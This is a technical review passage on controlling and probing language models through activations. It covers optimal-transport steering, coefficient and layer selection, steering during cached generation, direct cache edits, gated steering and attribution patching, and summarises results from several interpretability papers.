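*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) gives a common description of these methods. In this description, steering should turn the distribution of an activation's values on one kind of text, such as toxic comments, into its distribution on another kind, such as polite ones. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies how to do this with the least movement.

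If both distributions are bell curves, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the answer is:

T(a) = m₂ + (s₂/s₁)(a − m₁)

An activation two standard deviations above the first mean moves to two standard deviations above the second. When the spreads are equal, the formula reduces to a + (m₂ − m₁), which is contrastive activation addition with a coefficient of 1. Adding the difference in means is therefore the right transport only if activations from the two kinds of text have the same spread.

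If the first distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the second has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, an activation of 4 should stay at 4, because it is two standard deviations above both means. Adding the difference in means moves it to 6, four standard deviations above the second mean. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the spreads of activations on toxic and non-toxic sentences differ in Gemma-2-2B. Their method fits a slope as well as a shift.

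Many methods replace an activation a with ωa + β. When ω is 1, the method adds β to the activation. When ω is 0, it replaces the activation with β. One early method does this by setting an activation to its average on the target text, which is mean ablation with the target text as the reference set. Other methods use an ω between 0 and 1 and no β, which only dampens the activation.

Transport matches distributions of activations, so a given prompt may not get the activation it would have had in its own matched source run. The method also treats each activation separately, so it can get every one right and still produce an unusual combination.

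Rodríguez and colleagues set the strength by mixing the old and new values, (1 − λ)a + λT(a), with λ between 0 and 1. They contrast this with earlier methods, whose coefficients have no fixed limit. When T only adds a fixed vector, the two formulas are identical except that λ stops at 1, where the average activation reaches the target average. In text-to-image models, they used λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 to make pictures partly or fully resemble styles such as watercolour and anime. In language models, their method reduced toxic output by a factor of up to 7.5 with little loss of general ability.

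Rodríguez and colleagues also steer many layers at once. A shift in one layer carries through to the next, so vectors computed separately for each layer would apply much of the same shift twice. To avoid this, they compute the map for the first layer, rerun the model with that map in place, compute the map for the second layer from the new activations, and so on.

### Choosing the layer and the coefficient

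Experimenters have to search for a good layer and coefficient because no formula gives them. The safe procedure uses three separate sets of prompts: one to build the vector, one to compare layers and coefficients, and one to test the best combination. Shih and colleagues used 45, 32 and 64 prompts respectively in their main comparison. When a large sweep has no separate test set, luck inflates the best score. Da Silva and colleagues tried eight strengths and eight numbers of heads at every layer, up to 2,048 combinations for a model with 32 layers, and tested on 50 word pairs per task. They acknowledge that taking the best result is optimistic.

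The best layer for steering varies. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL towards weddings, the vector worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and became less effective after that. At layer 6, over 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Nadaf's vectors also mostly worked best in early layers, but Da Silva and colleagues found that the best layer differed widely between models and tasks, and that some models didn't respond to steering at any layer.

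When searching over coefficients, researchers also need to measure side effects, since a vector that makes every continuation mention weddings may also make the text incoherent. Stoehr and colleagues use KL divergence to measure how much the probabilities of all tokens change. Turner and colleagues check how well the steered model predicts ordinary text. Their wedding vector improved predictions on sentences about weddings and left them about the same on unrelated ones.

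To compare vectors, some papers fit a straight line to the metric at several coefficients and report the slope. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) calls this slope steerability. The slope can depend strongly on the range of coefficients. In the tanh model with a = b = 0 and v = 2, the metric rises by 3.86 as the coefficient goes from 0 to 1, but by only 0.14 from 1 to 2.

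The strength of an intervention depends on the length of the vector v as well as the coefficient λ, so a better measure than λ alone is the length of λv divided by the length of a typical patch difference. Some steering vectors that work well are, once scaled by λ, much longer than a typical patch difference.

### Whether steering recreates the model's own activation

A steering vector that makes a model translate might work by putting the model in the state it is normally in when it translates. Shih and colleagues tested this idea, which they call the correspondence hypothesis. If it is right, patching in the activation from a correct prompt at the same site should also make the model translate, and the vector should still work when scaled to the length of the natural difference between the two runs' activations.

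They chose one setting per model in which steering works well. In Qwen2.5-7B, a function vector added after layer 7 with a coefficient of 15 makes the model turn present-tense verbs into the past tense. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector added after layer 8 with a coefficient of 10 makes the model translate English into Spanish. They applied all interventions at the last token of each of 64 new prompts with shuffled examples, and measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

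As a reference, they replaced the last token's residual stream after the chosen block and every later block with the one from the correct prompt. Both models then scored the right answer above the wrong one on every prompt, and the metric rose by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. The last replacement sets the vector from which the model predicts, so this increase is roughly the whole gap between the two runs. The table gives the other effects as fractions of this increase.

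| Intervention at one block | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| patch from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| function vector at natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| the prompt's own patch difference, lengthened to match | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| average patch difference from other prompts, lengthened to match | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
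| random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Both predictions failed. The one-block patch produced less than 2% of the reference effect. The function vectors produced 54% and 82% of it, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the median patch difference and had almost no effect at natural length.

The shorter vectors may still have a small effect, however. If the effect were proportional to length, Qwen's vector at natural length would have an effect of 0.544/77, or 0.0071, and the measured value was 0.0073. For Llama, the same calculation gives 0.032, which is within the 95% interval around the measured 0.017. The direction may have a similar effect per unit of length at both lengths, in which case the natural change is too small to matter. This still counts against the hypothesis, because the successful vector takes the model far beyond its usual state.

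The failure of the one-block patch is weaker evidence. The examples earlier in the prompt remain shuffled, so heads in later blocks still read the wrong pairings. Shih and colleagues also chose the blocks because steering worked there, and a patch may need a different block. If they list each head by layer and then head number, as is usual, the heads that supplied the vectors are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama. In that case, the correct prompt's activation at block 7 or 8 might not yet contain those heads' output. Task vectors, which are also patches at one layer, often work when the experimenter searches all the layers and the new prompt has no misleading examples.

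The equal-length controls gave different results in the two models. In Llama, only the function vector for the right task had much effect. In Qwen, the other task's vector worked slightly better than the right one, and the two patch differences also worked well. Most of the effect in Qwen therefore doesn't depend on using the right task's vector, although a random direction had much less effect. An experimenter who tested only the function vector would have found strong steering in both models and missed this difference.

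In another test, across four tasks, Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual block and subtracted it at a later one. If the blocks in between had turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector removed the effect unless they did so late, from blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. They also changed which labels stood for right and wrong answers. The unsteered models usually followed the new assignment, but the effect of steering didn't switch with it, so the vector doesn't act as a general signal for "the correct answer".

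Shih and colleagues showed that an edit to a model's internal state can work in the way the hypothesis describes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track which of eight states a series of moves has reached, writing down the state after every move. Each state has two visible bits, which depend only on which moves occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. They then changed the activation at the token for the hidden bit, without changing the written token, and checked the next state.

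If the model computes from the edited bit, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so 80% of the time under one set of rules for the moves and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. With the same edit but a different next move, the predicted state changed accordingly, which would not happen if the vector merely favoured one answer. The edit failed in a model trained only on final answers, so a model seems to need practice in writing down the state before it can compute from an edited state in this way.

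This edit also adds a difference of averages to a new run. It takes the average activation for one value of the hidden bit, subtracts the average for the other, and keeps the part in 16 chosen directions. An edit made this way can therefore change a state that the model goes on to use. Unlike in ordinary steering, though, the experimenters knew which token held the state and what the next step should be, and they added the difference without rescaling it. A function vector for the same task also produced the intended next state on 64.3% of test examples. It was 2.19 times as large as the edit, and no more than 13.4% of its squared length lay in the 16 directions. The two interventions changed the output in similar ways, although the vectors they added were mostly different.

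Shih and colleagues compared steering with patching on only two model-task pairs, which they chose because steering was effective there. The comparison shows that steering can succeed without recreating the natural activation at that site, but not how often this happens.

### How often steering works

Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their 11 tasks included the past tense, antonyms, capitals and translation to and from English. They compared each model's accuracy when steered without examples to its accuracy when given five examples. The table shows the share of model-task combinations in which steering reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

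| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With the default settings, most combinations reached less than half the accuracy that five examples give. Searching for better settings helped a lot, but about a quarter still fell below that mark. Translation out of English was especially unreliable, and worked better with vectors from 64 or 128 heads than with vectors from a few. For capitals in Mistral-7B, the vector became effective only at 128 heads and kept improving up to 512, half the model's heads. This conflicts with the assumption that a handful of heads carry the task. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architectures, including size, number of heads and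 vocabulary, but found no clear pattern.

In a newer test, Nadaf used 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and reported the best layer and coefficient for each. Past-tense vectors reached 82% to 98% accuracy in all six models. Accuracy at naming a word's category was 8.5% in base Llama and 90.2% in base Gemma. In the same Llama model, vectors for English-to-Spanish translation reached 83% with the wording Nadaf used to build them, but 66% with other wordings. Vectors for reversing the sentiment of a phrase failed in both versions of Mistral.

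Nadaf's prompts all name the task, as in "The opposite of {X} is", so the model can identify the task without the vector. Across tasks, accuracy with steering correlated strongly with accuracy without it (0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model). The vectors still raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points. They probably help a model do something it can already partly do, which would explain some of the variation between models.

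A steering vector that works well on average can still fail on individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) built on earlier evidence that the same vector can shift behaviour the wrong way on some prompts. It studied contrastive activation addition in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the individual patch differences pointed in nearly the same direction as their average, and when the two sets of activations overlapped less along that direction. Changing the style of the prompts used to build a vector changed its direction but had little effect on its performance, so a behaviour doesn't seem to have one correct steering vector.

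Bhattarai and Alhanai extended this work to six newer models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor compares the length of the vector with the spread of the activations behind it:

signal-to-noise ratio = |v|² / (variance of the source activations + variance of the receiving activations)

Each variance is the sum over all entries of the activation. Across models, datasets and layers, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, and 0.74 after controlling for the dataset or the layer. In simulated data with a known true direction, a high ratio mostly indicated that the average difference pointed close to that direction. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, so a high ratio doesn't guarantee that the model will write fluent text under steering. But an experimenter already has the activations after building the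 vector, so they can check the ratio with almost no extra computation before running any steered prompts.

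## Steering at every step of generation

Generating a 200-token answer takes about 200 forward passes, and an experimenter who wants to steer the answer has to choose which passes to change. The choice matters because a transformer stores and reuses part of its earlier computation, so an edit at one token can still affect the output hundreds of tokens later.

### Generation and the key-value cache

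To generate text, a model first processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, called the prefill. The logits at the last position determine the first new token. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, while other methods draw a token at random using probabilities computed from the logits. The program appends the new token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

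The program stores each token's keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step. This works because heads attend only backwards. A new token can't change anything at earlier positions, and processing it uses nothing from those positions except their keys and values. After the prefill, each pass processes one token, reading the cache and adding that token's keys and values to it.

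A steering hook can be active during the prefill, during the later passes, or during both:

1. Run the model on the prompt and fill the cache. Keep the hook on if the schedule is "prompt only" or "both".
2. Choose the next token from the logits at the last position.
3. Run the model on that token alone. Keep the hook on if the schedule is "new tokens only" or "both".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

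If experimenters steer only at new tokens, the first new token is unsteered, because the model predicts it from the last position of the prompt. They can avoid this by also steering at that position.

### How edits accumulate

Suppose an experimenter adds a vector v to the residual stream after layer 8 at token 50. Layers 9 and up compute their keys and values for token 50 from the edited stream, and these go into the cache. At token 51, attention heads in those layers read the edited entries, even if the experimenter no longer adds v. Part of the edit then enters the stream at token 51 and affects that token's own keys and values from layer 10 on. The edit can also change which token the model generates, in which case every layer processes different text from then on.

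To see how fast edits can build up, suppose the prompt has 40 tokens and a head gives every position the same attention weight. After 10 edited new tokens, the head reads 50 positions, of which 10 (20%) carry the edit. The table compares the schedules, counting only positions that the hook edited directly.

| Schedule | After 10 new tokens | After 40 | After 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| last prompt token only | 2% | 1.25% | 0.5% |
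| whole prompt | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| each new token | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The effect of editing the prompt fades as the answer grows, while the effect of editing each new token builds up. If a head in layer 9 copies v unchanged, the newest token receives v from the hook plus a fraction of v from the cache. The total is 1.2v after 10 edited tokens, 1.5v after 40 and 1.8v after 160, although the hook adds only v each time. Later layers can add more. A coefficient that works well for one-word answers may therefore be too large for long ones.

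Real attention is not uniform. For example, the name mover heads in GPT-2 small attend mostly to one name. A head that attends mostly to one edited token gets nearly the full edit from the start, while a head that attends mostly to an unedited token may never get much of it. Some models also have heads that attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Once the answer is longer than that window, every token these heads attend to has been edited.

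Turning the hook off leaves the edited entries in the cache, so earlier steering can affect later tokens through the cache as well as through the words already written. To separate these two effects, an experimenter can stop steering after 50 tokens and continue the answer twice, once from the edited cache and once from a cache recomputed from the same text without steering. Any steered behaviour in the second continuation must come from the words already written. The difference between the two continuations comes from the cache.

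A hook that edits only the newest position carries out a different intervention if the program runs without a cache. The program then reprocesses the whole text at every step, and the hook leaves all the earlier tokens unedited, so its edits don't accumulate as they would in cached values.

### Why an ordinary patch stops at the prompt

An activation patch needs a source activation for each position it overwrites. Two prompts can be aligned token by token, but the answers the model generates from them soon diverge. If the fifth new token is "Paris" in the source run and "the" in the receiving run, the source run has no activation that corresponds to "the".

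One solution is to patch only the prompt, not the generated tokens. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) does this with Qwen3 models, which can write out their reasoning before answering (thinking on) or answer directly (thinking off). The study uses 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas or a minimum number of words. For 10% to 20% of the prompts, depending on model size, the response passes the check in one mode and fails in the other.

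When an instruction passes in only one mode, the patch saves the output of one attention block, MLP or whole layer at every prompt token in that mode. It writes these values into the prompt of the failing run, lets the model generate a complete new answer of up to 4,096 tokens, and checks the instruction again.

The hook stays attached during generation but acts only when a forward pass contains more than one token. Without this condition, the hook would write prompt activations onto every new token. In code that trims the saved activations to fit, each new token would get the activation of the first prompt token. The model would still produce text, so the bug could go unnoticed.

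Thinking helped models follow "planning" instructions, which require counting or coordinating parts of the answer, but hurt with "precision" instructions, which require an exact form, such as all lower case. Averaged over layers and over attention and MLP patches, patching corrected 32–58% of precision failures and 14–40% of planning failures, depending on the model. The difference between the two rates was 8 percentage points in the smallest model and about 30 in the largest one patched (14 billion parameters). Senthil Kumar suggests that some of the benefit for planning arises while the model writes its reasoning, so a patch to the prompt can't reproduce it.

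However, these patches should have changed nothing. The prompts for the two modes are identical except that the thinking-off prompt ends with an empty reasoning block. The patch copies only the positions before that block, where the two runs have the same activations apart from rounding.

The results fit this explanation. Patches to attention, MLPs and whole layers restored almost equal shares of the failures in every model (40.0% for all three in one case). When at least one attention or MLP patch restored an instruction, over three quarters of the attention and MLP patches tried on it succeeded on average. Rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks, and the texts then diverge. The original and patched runs may also have differed in some other way. The precision failures occur with thinking on, and small differences can grow more over long reasoning, which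 could explain the gap. Patching each failing run with its own activations would show how many answers recover without activations from another run, but the paper describes no such control.

Regenerating whole answers is also slow. The 14-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, so trying three kinds of patch at each layer takes 120 generations per failed instruction. On one A100-class GPU, the full sweep took a few hours for the smallest model and about a day for the largest.

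### One edit to the cache

An experimenter can also edit the cached keys and values directly. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, did this with models that write code. Their prompts describe a task and end with the same suffix of formatting instructions. After the prefill, they edit the suffix's cached keys and values once, and every new token can attend to the changed entries. In most tests they also block attention to the task description, so the model has to rely on the suffix.

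In one test, researchers took a source prompt that showed a program in one programming language and a receiving prompt that showed none. They copied the state of the 39 suffix tokens from the source run into the receiving run, then asked the model for the program in another language. This is an activation patch on the cache, or on the running memory that RWKV-7 has instead. Across four models, 93–100% of the resulting programs passed all six unit tests, counting only source states that still gave a correct program when the model couldn't look back at the example. None passed without a patch or with random noise of the same size.

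Averaging the states from several source languages worked in 76 of 80 cases for two ordinary algorithms, but in only 48 of 77 for two invented ones. One invented algorithm adds 1 to each digit of a number and sums the results. In Gemma-4-31B, the average state produced a plain digit sum, without the step of adding 1, in all ten target languages, while states from single source prompts produced the right algorithm in 42 of 50 cases.

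A single cache edit can work only if the model reads the task from the edited positions. Christensen and colleagues screened 26 models by blocking attention to the description after the prefill, and chose the three that still coded best. They also trained two kinds of small transformer on artificial data. Those whose heads could attend to only eight tokens passed 99% of the hardest edit tests, while those with unrestricted attention passed 9%, although they predicted the data almost equally well. Unrestricted heads can attend to the description at any step, so training puts little pressure on the model to store the task in the suffix. Once these models could no longer attend to the description, they scored only 8%, even with the right prompt and no edit.

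Some language models combine attention with a running memory. In Qwen3.6-27B, blocking the cached description leaves information about it in that memory, so Christensen and colleagues edited the memory too.

### Fixed and recomputed vectors

The cache edit largely failed on Mistral-Small-3.2. With the description visible, the edit was too weak to override the original instructions. Blocking the description made the edit more successful but made the model much worse at coding overall. Christensen and colleagues therefore compared both versions of the edit with two kinds of per-step steering. Both kinds add a vector at every layer for the last prompt token and each new token.

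The first kind uses a fixed vector, computed from many pairs of prompts. Each pair has a source prompt x for the target task and a prompt y for the original task. The model writes a program for x, then processes that same program after each of the two prompts, so every program token in one run has a match in the other. The vector is the difference between the activations at matching tokens, averaged over all tokens of the program and over all pairs.

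The second kind recomputes the vector at each step:

v at step t = average over pairs of [activation after x and the text so far − activation after y and the text so far]

Here "the text so far" is what the steered model has written. Every source run therefore processes the same answer as the receiving run, which solves the matching problem.

The recomputed vector can be an exact patch at every token. Suppose there is one pair of prompts, y is the receiving prompt itself, and the experimenter edits a single layer at the last prompt token and each new token. Adding the full difference then sets each activation to its source value. If the edit came after the last layer, the model would write whatever it would have written for the source prompt, and we would learn nothing about where it stores the task. Averaging over other prompts and using a smaller coefficient make the edit less like an exact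 patch.

In a sweep from 0.0625 to 1, the best coefficient for the fixed vector was 0.25. For the recomputed vector, the coefficient was 0.0625, or 0.125 for switching between loops and recursion. Small coefficients can add up to a large shift because the hook acts at every layer. If the shift were the same at each layer and carried through unchanged, a coefficient of 0.0625 would add the whole difference after 16 layers, and 0.25 would do so after four.

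A fixed vector requires one addition per edited site. To recompute the vector at every step, the model must also process each new token after every source prompt and keep a separate cache for each prompt, so with 10 pairs it processes 21 tokens to generate one. But a recomputed vector can adapt to the text. Halfway through a variable name, the model may predict the same next letters from both source prompts in a pair, so the difference between their activations may be small. At the start of a loop, the difference may be large. A fixed vector adds the same amount in both places. Recomputing has a weakness if the steered text goes wrong, because the vector then comes from source prompts followed by text that the model would be unlikely to generate from them.

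Christensen and colleagues conclude from the comparison that a model may store the task in the suffix, the description, the code it has already written, or a mixture of these. The right schedule therefore depends on the model.

### Changing the strength at each token

It's also possible to keep one vector and vary only its strength. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), from Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, puts a gate h between 0 and 1 on each steered layer:

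new activation = (1 − h) × a + h × T(a)

T is any steering method. If T(a) = a + λv, the result is a + hλv, so the gate multiplies the coefficient. The gate is a logistic classifier, h = sigmoid(θ·a + b), where the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train the classifier to distinguish examples of the unwanted behaviour, such as toxic sentences, from neutral text that steering should not affect.

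The paper trains the gate on the average activation of each sentence because individual tokens have no labels, and a toxic sentence may begin harmlessly. But during generation, the gate scores one token at a time. If the classifier is poor at some layer, h may stay near 0.5, so every token is steered at about half strength. The paper suggests skipping such layers for a more cautious experiment.

The gate needs 2d + 2 arithmetic operations per token at a layer of width d. For d = 4,096, that is 8,194 operations, a tiny fraction of what the layer itself uses.

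The gate is trained on unsteered activations, but during generation it receives activations that earlier layers have already steered. This mismatch may help limit how much the steering accumulates across layers. Suppose an activation a starts at 2, which points towards toxic text, the gate is h = sigmoid(a), and steering subtracts 4h at each of two layers. At the first layer, the gate is 0.88 and steering moves a to −1.52. If a reaches the second layer unchanged, the gate there is only 0.18 and a ends at −2.24. Subtracting 4 at both layers would take it to −6. The same feedback could weaken edits that return through the cache, provided the gate still works on steered activations.

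Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report a better trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving general ability than the same steering methods achieve at uniform strength, and better results than three earlier conditional methods. One of these, CAST, turns steering on or off based on the similarity between an activation and a reference vector. When the team trained the gate and the steering function together, they had to penalise changes to neutral text, because otherwise the gate learned to stay close to 1 everywhere.

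### Reasoning traces and long answers

When source tokens have no matching position in the receiving run, another option is to choose one position there and copy activations from many source tokens into it, one at a time. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, applied this to Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 arithmetic word problems. The model reasons step by step in the source run and answers directly in the receiving run. For each reasoning token and each head, they copy the head's output at that token into the position just after "The answer is" in the receiving run. Although the method is called "sequential", it does not edit successive steps of generation.

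Patching all the heads from one reasoning token took about 30 seconds on an RTX 6000 Ada GPU. A 60-token reasoning trace would take half an hour, and 32 such traces about 16 hours.

Patching single heads had no meaningful effect. Dura and colleagues then grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, picked the three best heads for each group, and patched them all together. This moved the direct answers towards the step-by-step ones. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations didn't reproduce the shift. The weaker effect between problems suggests that the patch partly carries facts about the particular problem. One of these facts may be the answer itself, since a reasoning trace often states the result before "The answer is".

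For a long answer with no single decisive token, the metric can cover the whole text. Generative causal mediation, from Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, starts with two prompts that differ in one word, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse". The model writes an answer to each. The experimenter then patches one head in the prose prompt with its value from the verse prompt and computes:

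M = log-probability of the verse answer − log-probability of the prose answer

As in the chart-reading study, each log-probability is a sum over the answer's tokens. Both answers are fixed in advance, so the texts can't diverge and nobody has to judge a new answer for every head. They rank heads by M itself rather than by its change, which gives the same order for a given pair because the unpatched value is the same for every head. For 50 pairs and a model with 1,600 heads, scoring both answers takes 160,000 passes.

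Summing the change from patching over a long answer can hide where the effect occurs. After three lines of verse, a fourth is likely whether or not the head is patched, so the first few tokens may account for most of the change. Plotting the change for each token would show where it occurs.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used the ranking to steer three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters towards verse and away from sycophancy. The sycophancy prompts ask for a critique of a haiku that the user claims to love or hate. When they steered only a small share of the heads, heads chosen by the ranking worked better than heads chosen at random or with probes. They built a separate vector for each token position and added it at the same position in the new prompt, so the steering can affect the answer only through the cache. A drawback is that the vector for position 12 may not suit the word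 there in a differently worded prompt.

### Signs of damage

Too much steering can ruin an answer even when the target behaviour still appears in it. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried steering coefficients from 1 to 10 and steered between 1% and 100% of attention heads. Success rose with both up to a point that depended on the task, then levelled off and fell. The researchers had another language model rate each answer separately for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency, because a fluent poem may have nothing to do with the question.

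Program code allows a stricter test, because it either runs correctly or doesn't. Christensen and colleagues gradually moved the cached state in Gemma-4-31B from one function to another. The output switched abruptly between the two. The model wrote fewer valid programs near the switch, so a medium steering strength can do more harm than a higher one. It also wrote fewer valid programs when they moved the state far past the target.

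Removing components at every step can also do damage unrelated to their function. Dura and colleagues set their chosen heads to zero at each token of step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy fell from 65.6% to 0%. Zeroing the same number of random heads lowered it to 37.5%, a loss of almost half the original accuracy. When the model answered directly, zeroing the chosen heads lowered accuracy from 31.3% to 12.5% and zeroing random ones lowered it to 15.6%, a difference of one problem out of 32. Some of the failed answers had lost the phrase "The answer is", mixed in details from the example problem, or garbled the numbers. Answers with these faults count as wrong even if the model can still do some of the arithmetic.

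Scoring an answer in stretches, for instance every 50 tokens, makes drift easier to see, because an average over the whole text can hide a decline towards the end. If the target behaviour fades under a prompt-only edit, a likely reason is the growing share of unedited tokens. If fluency declines under edits to every new token, the experimenter can lower the coefficient as the answer grows, or stop editing after the first few dozen tokens and check whether the behaviour continues.

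## Attribution patching: many patches from one gradient

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for every site. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each one once would take more than eight years at ten patched runs a second. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

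### From the patch difference to the gradient

The exact effect of a patch is Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a). If δ is small, the metric changes at a nearly constant rate between a and a + δ, so

Δ ≈ g·δ

where g is the gradient of M with respect to a in the receiving run. For a vector, g·δ is a dot product: multiply the change in each entry by that entry's gradient, and add up the results. With g = (2, −1) and δ = (0.5, 0.3), the estimate is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The formula leaves out curvature and everything beyond it.

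A single backward pass gives the gradients at all sites because it computes each one from the gradients later in the network. Suppose one component outputs x, a later one computes y = 3x, and the metric is M = x + 2y. The backward pass first computes the gradient at y, which is 2. It then computes the gradient at x by adding the direct contribution, 1, to the contribution through y, 3 × 2, which gives 7. The gradient at x therefore includes the response of later components, as the effect of an exact patch does.

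Training uses the same backward pass to get gradients with respect to the weights. In attribution patching, the weights stay fixed, and the experimenter keeps the gradients with respect to the activations. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes developing the method at the AI company Anthropic in early 2022, after his colleague Chris Olah suggested looking at gradient-based approximations. According to Kramár and colleagues, researchers had used similar formulas since 2016 to decide which parts of a network to delete.

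The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the source prompt and save the activations at every site of interest.
2. Run the receiving prompt, save the same activations, and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from that metric and save the gradient at every site.
4. At each site, subtract the receiving activation from the source activation and take the dot product with the gradient.

### Which run supplies the gradient

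The gradient has to come from the receiving run, because the patch starts from that run's activations. This is the "corrupted" run when the patch is meant to restore behaviour and the "clean" run when it is meant to disrupt it, so papers can seem to disagree about which to use. Nanda restores behaviour and takes the gradient in the corrupted run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, disrupt it and take the gradient in the clean run, as do Kramár and colleagues.

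The two directions can give very different estimates. In the altered run of the tanh model, M = 4·tanh(a + b), both a and b are 0 and the gradient is 4. The estimated effect of raising a by 2 is therefore 8, about twice the exact effect, although the metric can never exceed 4. In the intact run, where a and b are both 2, the curve is almost flat and the gradient is 0.0054. The estimated effect of lowering a by 2 is therefore −0.011, about a thirteenth of the exact effect.

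| How the components combine | Restoring a: estimate | Restoring a: exact | Disrupting a: estimate | Disrupting a: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roughly "A or B", 4·tanh(a + b) | +8 | +3.86 | −0.011 | −0.14 |
| "A and B", a·b | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| plain sum, a + b | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |

For "A and B", the estimate is exact because the metric is linear in a when b is fixed. Nanda points out that attribution patching misses behaviours that need two features at once, but activation patching also misses them if the experimenter restores one site at a time.

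The metric also needs a useful gradient in the receiving run. KL divergence from the unpatched model doesn't have one, because it is zero before the patch and can't be negative. That makes the unpatched run a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so every site would score zero. Syed and colleagues therefore use metrics such as the logit difference, although Conmy and colleagues had recommended KL divergence for their edge-search algorithm, ACDC.

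### What the estimate costs

With a start-of-text token, the Mary and John prompt has 15 positions. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each position takes 2,160 forward passes. If the two prompts differ only at the second name, their activations are identical before that point, so the experimenter can skip ten positions and run only 720. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, which brings the total to about four. By that count, the full sweep takes about 540 times as much compute as attribution patching, and the shorter sweep about 180 times as much.

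Nanda calculates a 30,000-fold saving for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. He calls such comparisons somewhat unfair, because an experimenter could first patch each head at all positions together and then split only the important heads by position. But the saving grows with the number of sites. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, or 552,960 sites over 15 positions, and scoring all of them still takes three passes.

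The dot products add almost no computation. Per token, they involve 9,216 numbers for the heads of GPT-2 small, whereas a forward pass uses about 85 million weights. The backward pass accounts for about half of the remaining computation and needs much more memory than a forward pass.

An ordinary forward pass can discard a layer's intermediate values once the next layer has its input. A backward pass needs those values, because the slope of a nonlinear function depends on its input and the slope of a product depends on both factors. Attribution patching therefore has to store them for every layer of the receiving run, along with the source activations. In Chinchilla, with two bytes per number, one copy of the neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt takes 5.4 gigabytes. Storing them for both runs, together with their gradients, takes about 16 gigabytes. If the software stores the full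 table of attention weights, doubling the prompt length quadruples the table's size. A model that fits on a GPU for exact patching may therefore not fit for attribution patching.

To save memory, the program can compute a layer's dot products as soon as the backward pass reaches that layer, then discard the gradients. It can also store the intermediate values of only some layers and recompute the rest, which takes roughly one more forward pass. Switching off the gradients for the weights saves about as much memory as the model occupies and avoids close to half of the arithmetic in the backward pass.

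A gradient applies to one receiving prompt and one metric. A second metric needs another backward pass, whereas a single run with an exact patch gives any number of metrics. An additional source prompt changes only δ, so it needs one more forward pass but no new backward pass. Comparing one receiving prompt with 100 source prompts therefore takes 101 forward passes and one backward pass.

### Ablation and steering from the same gradient

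Since g doesn't depend on the replacement value, an experimenter can estimate other interventions at the same site by changing δ. In the table, μ is the average activation over a reference set, A is the activation on a random input from that set, and v is a fixed vector.

| Intervention | δ | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| activation patching | a_source − a | g·(a_source − a) |
| zero ablation | −a | −g·a |
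| mean ablation | μ − a | g·(μ − a) |
| resample ablation | A − a, averaging the effects | g·(μ − a) |
| patching along v (of length 1) | (v·a_source − v·a)v | (v·a_source − v·a)(g·v) |
| steering with coefficient λ | λv | λ(g·v) |

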